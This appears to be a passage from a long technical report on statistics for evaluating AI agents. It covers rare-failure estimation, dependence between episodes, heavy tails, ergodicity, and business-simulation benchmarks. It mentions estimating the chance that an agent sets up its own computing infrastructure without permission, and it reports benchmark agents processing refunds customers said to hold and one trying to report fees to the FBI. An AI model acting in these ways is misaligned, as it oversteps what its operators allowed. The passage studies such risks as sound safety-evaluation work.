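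Applying importance sampling to agents is harder. The evaluator needs the probability of each output under both versions of the model, and making the altered copy used by Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights. They have tested only single responses, but they propose extending the method to conversations by multiplying the ratios p/g over all the model's turns. The user's replies cancel out because they come from the same simulator in both versions. The product could vary enormously over a run of 100 episodes, so it seems more practical to estimate the failure rate of one episode this way and calculate the distribution of the total by convolution.

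Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare failures from a network's internal activity, without finding an input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 1 in 10^40. In its experiments at the time of writing, the approach had not outperformed simpler methods based on importance sampling.

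### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Some rare events take many steps, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure without permission. Phuong and colleagues proposed the *milestone method* in 2024 to estimate how often an agent would complete such a task. The evaluator divides the task into ordered stages, measures the success rate of each stage from a starting point where the earlier ones are complete, and multiplies the rates:

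P(task) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 after 1) · P(stage 3 after 2) · …

Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 10% success rate, so the agent completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. If the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each stage and multiplies the four estimated success rates, the standard error of the result is 64% of the true rate. If the evaluator instead makes 400 attempts at the whole task, the standard error is five times the true rate, and 96% of such tests contain no success.

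*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with direct measurement on ten tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. GPT-4o did most of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo did the easier ones. The agents made 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each stage, starting later stages from their own successful attempts at the earlier ones.

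The measured success rate was within the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks when an attempt at the whole task counted as a success only if the agent completed every stage in the prescribed order. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents often reached the right answer by skipping or reordering stages. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, so they expect the bias to be larger in open-ended work such as fixing a large codebase. For dangerous tasks, underestimating the success rate makes an agent look safer than it is.

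They also tested a fallback for tasks on which the agent fails a stage every time. At each step, a human expert looks through several candidate actions, ordered from most to least likely, and picks the first useful one. If it is the ith on the list, the step contributes a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)) to the estimated success rate. This works like importance sampling with the wrong weights, because the factor is at most 1/2 even at a step where almost any action would work, and ten such steps would reduce the estimate to 1/1,024 or less. The estimates were far too low and had little correlation with the measured rates.

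### When every test of every stage fails

A test in which the agent fails every attempt at every stage gives an upper limit on the chance that it will complete the task. The limit depends on how many attempts the agent will have when deployed and on what it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) calculates this limit for a published evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages.

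They first find the highest success rates consistent with forty failures at 97.5% confidence. If each stage has the same success rate p, the probability of forty failures in a row is (1 − p)^40, which equals 2.5% when p = 8.8%. Unequal rates that give the same 2.5% probability have a smaller product, so the chance of passing all four stages without a failure is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

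If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In T attempts, each at a single stage, such a sequence can end at any of T − 3 points. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(T − 3) · 0.088⁴,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer search extends this to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. With a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty failures support a 1% limit for at most ten attempts. At that rate, the agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time if it had 169 attempts. An evaluation that reports only the chance of passing all four stages in one uninterrupted try would not show the effect of keeping progress.

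The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. To limit the completion risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-stage task, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure resets progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

These limits assume that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that it is never more likely to pass a stage in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The bias found by Højmark and colleagues gives a reason to doubt both. A condition shared by all the attempts can break the second assumption even if the average success rates are correct. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has a password that lets it pass every stage, and in the rest it fails every stage. Each stage then has a 1% success rate when tested in a fresh deployment.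 For two stages with progress kept, the formula gives a 0.01% chance of completing both within two attempts, but the true chance is 1%.

### Adding a rare event to the total score

Except for extrapolation from run totals, these methods estimate the probability of a single output, failure or completed task. To get a tail probability for the total score, the evaluator also needs the event's score, and can then add the event to the list of possible episode scores and repeat the convolution. For the invented agent, an event that occurs in one episode in 10,000 changes the probability of a total score below 0 as follows.

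| Score of the rare event | Share of runs with the event that end below 0 | Tail probability | Mean bad total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rare event | – | 5.1% | −14 |
| −20 | 14% | 5.2% | −14 |
| −60 | 59% | 5.6% | −14 |
| −200 | 100% | 6.0% | −35 |

The event occurs in 1% of runs in each case. A loss of 20 points hardly matters because the agent can usually earn it back, but a loss of 200 points puts every run that includes it below the threshold. The larger loss raises the tail probability by less than a fifth and makes the average shortfall among runs below the threshold about two and a half times as large, so reporting the tail probability alone would leave out most of the damage.

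The probability in this calculation should be the average over the episodes the agent will meet. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability instead, and using that for every episode would greatly overstate the risk unless the agent will keep receiving the worst prompt. Their proxy, the chance that the model produces one specific sentence, would understate the risk because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

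As with the failure rate, uncertainty about the event's probability carries over to the total. If an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the tail probability with a loss of 200 points could be from 5.2% to 14%.

An evaluator who has only an upper limit on the chance of the event during a run can add that limit to the tail probability for runs without the event. If forty failed tests limit the risk of completing a dangerous task to 1% over the attempts available in a run, the invented agent's tail probability is at most 5.1% + 1% = 6.1%. This upper limit holds however the event and the ordinary failures are related. It doesn't limit the mean bad total, which could still be very low if the event's loss is large enough.

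## Episodes that influence each other

Convolution, like every other method that builds a run out of single episodes, requires the episodes to be independent. They often aren't when an agent remembers earlier work or works in surroundings it has already changed. This dependence can make bad totals several times as common without changing the average score, so an evaluator has to look at the order of the results as well as their sizes.

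### How dependence enters a test

Episodes influence each other most directly through memory. *PATH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from a stream of tasks, defines P_q(H) as the agent's expected score on task q after a history H of earlier tasks. Performance is path-dependent when P_q(H) changes with the content or order of H. Such an agent's failure rate on a task depends on its history.

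Carrying memory from one episode to the next can also lower an agent's success. In an exploratory test, *MemBodied* (2026) stopped clearing a robot-control model's memory between episodes. Mean success over five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, although success rose on one task. The model was trained with its memory always cleared between episodes, so the result may not hold for agents that learn to use memory that lasts across episodes.

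An evaluator can bring episodes closer to independence by clearing the agent's memory before each one. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this practice with asking a series of questions in the same environment without a reset. But if the operator will leave the memory on, a test that clears it measures a different agent from the one that will be used.

Keeping an agent's memory on between episodes greatly reduces the statistical information an evaluation provides. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a coding agent worked through 500 software-repair tasks in one fixed order with its memory intact, four times for each configuration. Each configuration therefore has 2,000 attempts but only four independent totals. Because the order never changed, those totals also can't show how much the order matters.

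Episodes can also influence each other through the environment. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that serve simulated customers and share a database across a short series of episodes. In early trials, some agents processed refunds that the customer had told them to hold off on. Later episodes meant to test whether the agent remembered the refund were then counted as successes because the database already showed it. The paper therefore adopted a rule that an episode succeeds only if the required change happens during that episode. Across 9,940 episodes, 22 of the memory tests began with the change already in place, so they counted as failures.

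A shared limit on computing resources can affect every episode in a test. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes tasks where some models begin by installing large software packages. Under tight memory limits, the installation crashes before the agent has written any of its solution, while an approach that uses less memory keeps running. Repeating the test on the same set-up therefore can't show how the agent would do on a different one.

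Using the same random seeds, the numbers that fix an episode's starting conditions, helps when comparing agents. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) tested five versions of an embodied agent (one that acts through a body, such as a robot) on the same 100 seeds. In 29 of the episodes, only the version that could look up past experience succeeded, which separate seeds would have hidden. For a single agent, though, running 20 seeds five times each gives 100 episodes but only 20 starting situations. The same problem is more visible when an agent attempts the same task many times.

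### Learning within a run

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much language-model agents learn from one episode to the next. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. An agent plays each game for five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games, and may use what it learned in earlier episodes. They call this sequence a trial, which this report calls a run. Each agent has three trials per game, and nothing carries over between trials.

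Episode scores within a trial are dependent. With Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode scaffold, the average score rose by 5.1 points per episode, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game. When agents kept no experience between episodes, and so could not learn from one to the next, the average changed by −1.1 points per episode for Claude Opus 5 and +0.4 for both Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini. A trend of about one point per episode in either direction is therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

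Learning can also let one early result determine the later ones. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, an Opus 5 agent that rewrote its own instructions after each episode tried one fusion of higher-value gems, which failed. It then wrote an instruction never to attempt any fusion of that kind. Its scores over the five episodes were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, against a best possible score of 791. The last three scores are almost copies of one another, so an evaluator learns little more from all three than from one.

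This trial has both a trend and a dependence on luck, and an evaluator needs to separate them. The expected total is the sum of the expected scores at each position, and a trend that was the same in every trial would add no variance to the total. Variance increases when some trials find the good strategy and others never do. Deviations from one overall average mix the trend with luck, so it is better to subtract the average score at each position across trials. Three trials are too few to do this well. With three totals, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, even if the totals are normal. With 30 trials, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times.

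Li and colleagues found that after a drop in score, agents reached a new personal best in the next episode 22% of the time and human players 33%. They treat this comparison as descriptive because repeated observations from one run are not independent.

### The variance of a correlated total

The variance of any sum is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself:

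Var(S_n) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(X_i, X_j).

For independent episodes, only the n terms with i = j are left. Now suppose that the covariance depends only on how many episodes apart two scores are, and write γ_k for the covariance at a gap of k episodes, so that γ_0 is the ordinary variance. A run contains n − k pairs at gap k, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so

Var(S_n) = nγ_0 + 2 · Σ (n − k)γ_k, with k from 1 to n − 1.

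Dividing by n and letting the run grow gives the long-run variance that the normal approximation needed for rewards from a Markov chain,

σ² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …),

as long as the covariances shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.

To see the effect, let the invented agent's failures cluster. After a success it fails the next episode 1% of the time, and after a failure 51% of the time. It still fails in 2% of episodes overall, so its mean total is still 58. The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.5, and it halves with each further episode of separation. The long-run variance is therefore

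8.64 × [1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)] = 8.64 × 3 = 25.9.

The standard deviation of a 100-episode total rises from 29.4 to 50.9, and z for a threshold of 0 changes from −1.97 to −1.14. The exact figures below come from listing every way up to seven failures can fall into clusters.

| | Independent episodes | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 58 | 58 |
| Runs with no failure | 13.3% | 36.2% |
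| Total below 0, normal approximation | 2.4% | 12.7% |
| Total below 0, exact | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| Total below −50, normal approximation | 0.012% | 1.7% |
| Total below −50, exact | 0.093% | 3.7% |

Clustering concentrates the same number of failures in fewer runs, so more runs have no failures and more have many. At a threshold of 0, the normal approximation with the long-run variance is fairly close. It is much closer than convolution, which ignores the clustering and would still give 5.1%. At a threshold of −50, the normal approximation is still too low by a factor of two because of skewness.

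Dependence also changes how much testing and running time an operator needs. If it triples the long-run variance, 500 episodes estimate the mean score only as precisely as 167 independent ones. The number of episodes needed to bring the chance of a total below 0 down to 1%, according to the planning formula, rises from 139 to 417.

In principle, dependence can also help if an agent becomes more careful after a mistake, but there is little room for this when failures are rare. If the invented agent never failed twice in a row but still failed 2% of the time, the long-run variance would fall by only 4%, because consecutive failures were already unlikely. The variance would fall much further only if one failure prevented others for dozens of episodes.

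### Estimating the dependence from a log

An evaluator with dozens of whole runs needs no further adjustment for dependence within a run, because the variance of the runs' totals already includes it. With only one or a few long logs, three methods are available. All three assume that the agent's behavior doesn't change, so they suit an agent that has finished learning better than one that is still improving.

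The direct approach is to estimate the covariances.

1. Subtract the mean score from every score in the log of N episodes.
2. For each gap k, multiply each deviation by the one k episodes later, add up the products and divide by N. This estimates γ_k.
3. Choose a largest gap L, beyond which the estimates look like noise around zero.
4. Add up γ_0 and twice the estimates for gaps 1 to L, multiplying each by 1 − k/(L + 1), which stops the total from being negative.

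The cut-off matters because adding the terms for every gap without weights always gives zero, as the deviations add up to zero. The weights bias the estimate downwards. For the clustered agent, L = 10 gives an estimated variance 2.6 times that of independent episodes, while the true variance is 3 times as large.

With independent scores, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√N, so it takes 400 episodes for a correlation of 0.1 to reach two standard errors. When failures are rare, the estimate moves in larger steps than this suggests. Ten failures scattered at random over 500 episodes include two or more neighbouring pairs less than 2% of the time. The clustered agent would average five such pairs, so counting them would usually reveal the clustering. An agent with a correlation of 0.1 would average 1.2 pairs and show two or more only a third of the time, but that correlation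 would still raise the normal estimate from 2.4% to 3.7%.

*Batch means* avoid the choice of L by letting neighbouring episodes cancel or reinforce one another inside a total.

1. Cut the log into B consecutive batches of ℓ episodes each.
2. Add up the scores in each batch.
3. Calculate the variance of the B totals and divide it by ℓ.
4. Double ℓ and repeat. If the result keeps rising, the batches are still too short.

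For the clustered agent, batches of 10 episodes give a factor of 2.6 on average, and batches of 50 give 2.9. If the batch totals were normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimated from B batches would be about √(2/B) of its value, or 32% with 20 batches. This agent's totals are far from normal because a few clusters dominate them, and the error with 20 batches of 50 is closer to 70%. Reducing it to 10% would take roughly 1,000 batches, or 50,000 episodes.

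Resampling whole blocks gives the tail probability itself, without a normal curve.

1. Choose a block length ℓ, such as 20 episodes.
2. Draw a block of 20 consecutive episodes from a random position in the log, and repeat until there are five.
3. Join the five blocks into an artificial run of 100 and add up its scores.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, and take the share of totals below the threshold.
5. Try other block lengths, and report how much the answer moves.

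Resampling in blocks keeps clustered failures together except where a cluster is split at the join between blocks. For the clustered agent, blocks of one episode are the same as the ordinary bootstrap and give a variance factor of 1. Blocks of 5 raise the factor to 2.2 and blocks of 20 to 2.8, compared with 2.96 for real runs of 100. Longer blocks preserve more of the clustering, but a log contains fewer separate blocks. A log of 1,000 episodes holds 50 separate blocks of 20 and only about ten clusters of failures. With ten clusters, the true cluster rate could be anywhere from about half to 1.8 times the estimate.

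If the agent learns within a run, resampling shouldn't mix blocks from early and late episodes, so the natural block is the whole run. Three runs are too few for this as well, because resampling them with replacement gives only ten distinct samples (ignoring order), and the worst run makes up the entire sample one time in 27.

### Clustering by task

When an agent attempts each task several times, the dependence that matters is between attempts at the same task, however far apart they are in the log. If an agent cycles through ten tasks, neighbouring episodes can look unrelated even though every tenth episode repeats the same task.

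Suppose that one task in ten gives the invented agent a 20% failure rate and the other nine never cause a failure. The average failure rate is still 2%, and the total score for a run of 100 different tasks still falls below 0 in 5.1% of cases. For a run of ten tasks, each attempted ten times, that probability rises to 13.9%, because two or three hard tasks among the ten can be enough to bring the total below 0. To estimate this probability, the evaluator resamples in two stages, drawing ten tasks at random from the test and then ten recorded attempts from each.

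Milletarì and Kundu derive the matching formula for an average success rate. Let each of M tasks have its own success probability, let these probabilities vary between tasks with variance τ², and let the agent make N attempts at each task. The variance of the overall average is

(τ² + w/N)/M,

where w is the average over tasks of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance of a single attempt at a task with success probability ρ. More attempts per task shrink w/N and leave τ² alone. More tasks shrink both.

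They illustrate this with simulated data from 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, where the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measured average is 48%. If an evaluator treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Grouping the attempts by task gives 7.3 points, nearly three times as large. This grouped standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 tasks' success rates divided by √20. The main requirement is having enough tasks, since with 20 the standard error is itself uncertain by about 16%.

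The formula shows how different budgets would fare with the same spread of success rates. The last two columns are standard errors in percentage points.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | For these same tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Going from 20 to 100 attempts per task adds 1,600 attempts and hardly improves the last column. Running one attempt on each of 400 tasks improves it by a factor of nearly three.

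The two columns correspond to a distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The two can share one estimate and still need different intervals. In the simulated example, the uncertainty is 2.0 points for the 20 tasks themselves and 7.3 for new tasks, so the pooled figure of 2.5 is wrong for both.

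NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of that work, shows the effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore correctly rank one model above another on its own questions but give only weak evidence that the ranking would hold on new ones.

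Keller and colleagues favour a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods. It requires more assumptions than they do, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

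The statistical model also splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. Language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. On word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, they varied less between questions but answered the same question less consistently. Extra attempts at each question would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

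A test that covers only a few scaffolds leaves some uncertainty, even with unlimited tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks. Their reliability score is 1 when a ranking reflects only lasting differences between the things it ranks. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Infinitely many similar tasks would raise the model rankings' scores by at most 0.10, because a model's advantage often depends on its scaffold. Operators can ignore this source of uncertainty if they will deploy the exact system that the evaluator tested, but not if they plan to swap the scaffold.

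### Early bad luck and heavy tails

Correcting the variance is not always enough. The clearest theoretical example is the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each choice depends on all the earlier results. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it gives up, on average, by choosing inferior options, so high regret means a low total score.

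With the best-known algorithms, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of choices. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, prove a central limit theorem for the regret of two of them, Thompson sampling and UCB. With two options, normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a gap of 1 between the average rewards, the limiting normal distribution has mean 2 log T and variance 8 log T. After 10,000 choices, the mean regret is about 18 and the standard deviation is 8.6. Under that distribution, a regret above 1,000 would be more than 100 standard deviations from the mean and would practically never happen.

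In an earlier paper, Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that the chance is nothing like that small. For any algorithm that achieves the lowest possible growth of expected regret, and for most continuous rewards,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

over a wide range of large x. The relation fixes only the rate at which the probability falls, so it gives an order of magnitude: a regret above 1,000 has a chance of very roughly one in a thousand.

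The cause is an early mistake that the algorithm is slow to correct. If the best option happens to give low rewards in its first few trials, the algorithm classes it as inferior and rarely tries it again, so evidence against the mistake accumulates very slowly. About log T unlucky rewards are enough, and the probability of such a short streak shrinks as a power of T. The opposite mistake, overrating a poor option, corrects itself because the algorithm keeps choosing that option and observing its rewards. This mistake would persist only if the rewards were misleading over a number of choices proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn confirm that when regret is large, the inferior options have nearly always given their normal average rewards.

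The two theorems are compatible because they describe different runs. The normal limit covers runs in which the agent identifies the best option, which is nearly all of them, and the heavy tail comes from the few in which it doesn't. An evaluator with 50 test runs would most likely see only ordinary runs and estimate a variance of about 74. The true variance grows at least roughly in proportion to T, because the rare runs have such low scores.

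When each reward is either success or failure, the tail is lighter but still falls as a power of x. With two options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time, the standard algorithm KL-UCB has a tail of about x^(−1.43) by this formula, so the chance of more than 1,000 inferior choices would be about one in 20,000. Correlated rewards make the tail heavier, and expected regret can then grow as a power of T.

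Extra exploration makes very large regrets less likely but increases regret in an ordinary run. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much makes the probability of a regret above x fall at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Doubling the exploration would cut the chance of a regret above 1,000 from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

Language-model agents are not bandit algorithms, and they don't necessarily have a 1/x tail. But the gem-making agent made the same kind of mistake when it banned a whole class of fusions after a single failure, and the ban prevented the experiments that would have corrected it. A long-run variance estimated from runs without such a mistake would not reflect this risk at all.

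## Agents whose long runs differ from the average run

When failures cluster for only a few episodes at a time, a long run contains many clusters, and its average score settles near the agent's overall average. But some conditions, such as a faulty tool or an early conclusion that the agent never revises, last for an entire run. Running the agent for longer can't average these out, so it eventually stops reducing the chance that the total score falls below the threshold.

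### Two kinds of average

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines ergodicity by comparing two averages. If scores are arranged in a table with one row per run and one column per episode, the average down a column, over infinitely many runs, is the expected score for that episode. The average along a row, over one infinitely long run, is what a single agent earns per episode. The scores are ergodic if the two averages are equal for every column and, with probability 1, for every row.

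This definition is strict enough to exclude a shop that opens with full shelves, because its first days are better than its typical day. Baumann and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, which compares the row average only with columns far into the run. They prove that a Markov chain with finitely many states has this weaker property if it always ends up in the same group of states and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle. The agent with clustered failures meets this condition, so each of its runs would average 0.58 points per episode if the run lasted long enough.

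### Conditions that last the whole run

A *regime* is a condition that persists through a run and changes the agent's failure rate. Suppose the invented agent fails in 1% of episodes in nine out of ten runs, and in 11% of episodes in the other run. It still fails in 2% of episodes overall, and its mean total is still 58. But as a run gets longer, its average score per episode approaches either 0.79 or −1.31, rather than 0.58.

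| Episodes per run | Total below 0, independent failures | Total below 0, with regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 25% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 10.0% |

Regimes make very short runs slightly safer because they concentrate the failures in fewer runs. In longer runs, totals almost always end above 0 in the good regime and below 0 in the bad one, so the tail probability approaches 10%, the share of runs in the bad regime. Regimes make a larger difference at lower thresholds. With 100 episodes, they raise the share of runs that total below −50 from 0.09% to 8.7%.

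Any two episodes in the same run have a correlation of only 0.046, compared with 0.5 for neighbouring episodes of the clustered agent, so it is easy to overlook. But the correlation does not fade with distance, and a run of 100 episodes contains 4,950 pairs, so the standard deviation of the total rises from 29.4 to 69.2. Even with the correct standard deviation, a normal curve gives a 20% chance of a total below 0, twice the exact figure, and a 5.9% chance of a total below −50, a third too low. There is no long-run variance to use instead, because the sum of the covariances grows without limit.

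Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that an operator may deploy in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. They point out that a policy chosen for the best average over both places may not be the best one for either. Regimes can also come from surroundings that change over time or from other agents that are still learning. Or an agent can create its own regime, as the gem-making agent did with its ban on fusions.

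### Runs that can end for good

In the main version of the robot example, the robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where each trip has a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot and ends its deliveries forever. A direct trip scores about 89 points on average and a safe trip scores 80, so the direct route is better on average for a single trip.

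The robot survives N direct trips with probability 0.99^N, which is 37% for 100 trips. Its expected total over N trips is

8,910 · (1 − 0.99^N),

because a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 trips on average before someone destroys it, at 90 points each. The safe route earns 80N and overtakes the direct one at 23 trips. (If the robot used the time it saved for extra deliveries, the direct route would stay ahead for about 1,900 time steps, or 95 safe trips.) Over 100 trips, the safe route earns 8,000 points, and 59% of robots on the direct route finish with less.

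An average can still give the right answer here if it is the average total for a whole run. Multiplying the average score of one direct trip by 100 gives about 8,900 points, but the expected total for 100 trips is about 5,650. An evaluator makes this mistake by restarting the agent after every disaster and then multiplying the average episode score by the length of a run.

An *absorbing state* is one that a process can never leave, and Baumann and colleagues list such states among the causes of non-ergodic rewards. By their weaker definition, however, this robot is ergodic, because every robot on the direct route is eventually destroyed and both averages tend to 0. The two averages would stay different if a run could end in either of two ways, such as bankruptcy or a business secure enough never to fail.

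### Rewards that compound

Expected wealth can also grow while most players lose money. In a repeated coin toss, a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05 per round, so after 100 rounds the expected wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the starting amount. But a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 0.9^50 of the starting amount, or about 0.5%. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and about 86% of players get fewer.

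The expected wealth is so high because of a few extremely lucky players. More than half of it comes from players who get at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000. The size of each reward depends on the player's current wealth, which breaks the assumption that a reward depends only on the current state. Adding wealth to the state restores that assumption, but then the distribution of states never settles.

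The normal approximation applies to sums, but final wealth is a product. Its logarithm is a sum of 100 independent terms, each either ln 1.5 = 0.405 or ln 0.6 = −0.511, so it has a mean of −5.27 and a standard deviation of 4.58. Final wealth has a standard deviation of about 600,000 times the starting amount, so a normal curve fitted to it would put about half of its probability below any modest threshold, nearly all of it on negative wealth, which is impossible.

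| Final wealth below | Exact | Normal fit to the logarithm, half-step correction | Normal fit to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting amount | 86.4% | 86.4% | 50% |
| 1% of the starting amount | 54.0% | 54.0% | 50% |
| One millionth of the starting amount | 2.8% | 2.9% | 50% |

Taking logarithms also changes which policy looks best. In Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, the player may stake any fraction F of their wealth. Expected wealth is highest when F is 1. The average growth in the logarithm per round is

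½ · ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²),

which is highest at F = 0.25. With that stake, wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per round, and 31% of players lose money over 100 rounds instead of 86%.

The 2023 paper also trained a standard learning algorithm on the game, starting each player with 100. In 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds, the median player finished with 0.00025 when the algorithm had learned from plain rewards, and with 5,645 when it had learned from changes in the logarithm. For plain rewards, the mean of those 100 runs was 115, but the mean of a million runs was about 48,000. Small samples therefore tend to underestimate the mean of a compounding total, and they provide little information about its tail.

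Few agents gamble everything each round, but an agent that runs a shop and reinvests its profits in inventory has rewards that partly compound. The logarithm of its total score may be closer to normally distributed than the total itself.

### Evidence from simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* gives some of the clearest examples of runs that go wrong and don't recover. Its agents started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Runs usually started to go wrong when an agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of its delivery date, although it came later that day. The agent then failed to restock the machine and tried to find a problem that didn't exist.

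In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. An o3-mini agent typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four of its five runs and did well in the fifth, so its average of $572 is not typical of either outcome.

These look like absorbing states, but at least one wasn't. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up, sent useless messages for hundreds of turns, then realised that its products had arrived and began selling again. In a much longer simulation, perhaps every agent would eventually recover, and the runs would count as asymptotically ergodic. But if an operator's run ends after 2,000 messages, a breakdown lasting 800 of them can still ruin the total. These results suggest that some conditions last for a large part of a run, but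 they can't establish that any are permanent.

*Vending-Bench* also examined whether agents break down when their memory fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the memory filled was 0.17, which the paper takes as evidence against this explanation. But leaving out a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. Better evidence against it is that several models kept making sales long after their memory filled, for an average of 51 days in Sonnet's case. This matters to evaluators because, if breakdowns were tied to full memory, they would become much more likely at a predictable point in the run.

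The models in that test are old, and its creator, Andon Labs, has since replaced it. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a full simulated year, and the score is the final money balance. On the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 ± $2,094, over five runs each. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, over six runs each. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

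The higher averages are real progress, but they can't show whether some runs still derail. If the ± is the standard deviation between runs, the chance that Claude Opus 5 ends the year below its starting $500 is about one in six million under a normal distribution. If it is the standard error of a five-run average, the chance is 1.1%. Both calculations ignore the possibility of a separate group of derailed runs, which could still be fairly common even if none of the five runs derailed. The balances of the individual runs would be more informative.

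In *CEO-Bench*, agents run a simulated company for 500 days, and the rules make bankruptcy permanent. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of its three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt near day 190 in the other two. *CEO-Bench* reports its average survival as 294 ± 146 days, although no run ended near day 294. That average counts the surviving run as 500 days, and that company was still in business at the end. With two bankruptcies in three runs, the 95% interval for the chance of bankruptcy is 9% to 99%.

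All three runs used the same random seed, which keeps much of the simulated market the same, so the large gap between them probably came mostly from the model's own choices. The results can't show how much its outcomes would vary across markets.

An agent can also avoid bankruptcy and still finish below the threshold. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but none of their nine runs finished with more than $366,000 from a start of $1 million. If the threshold is the starting balance, all nine runs fell below it.

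### Breakdowns within a single task

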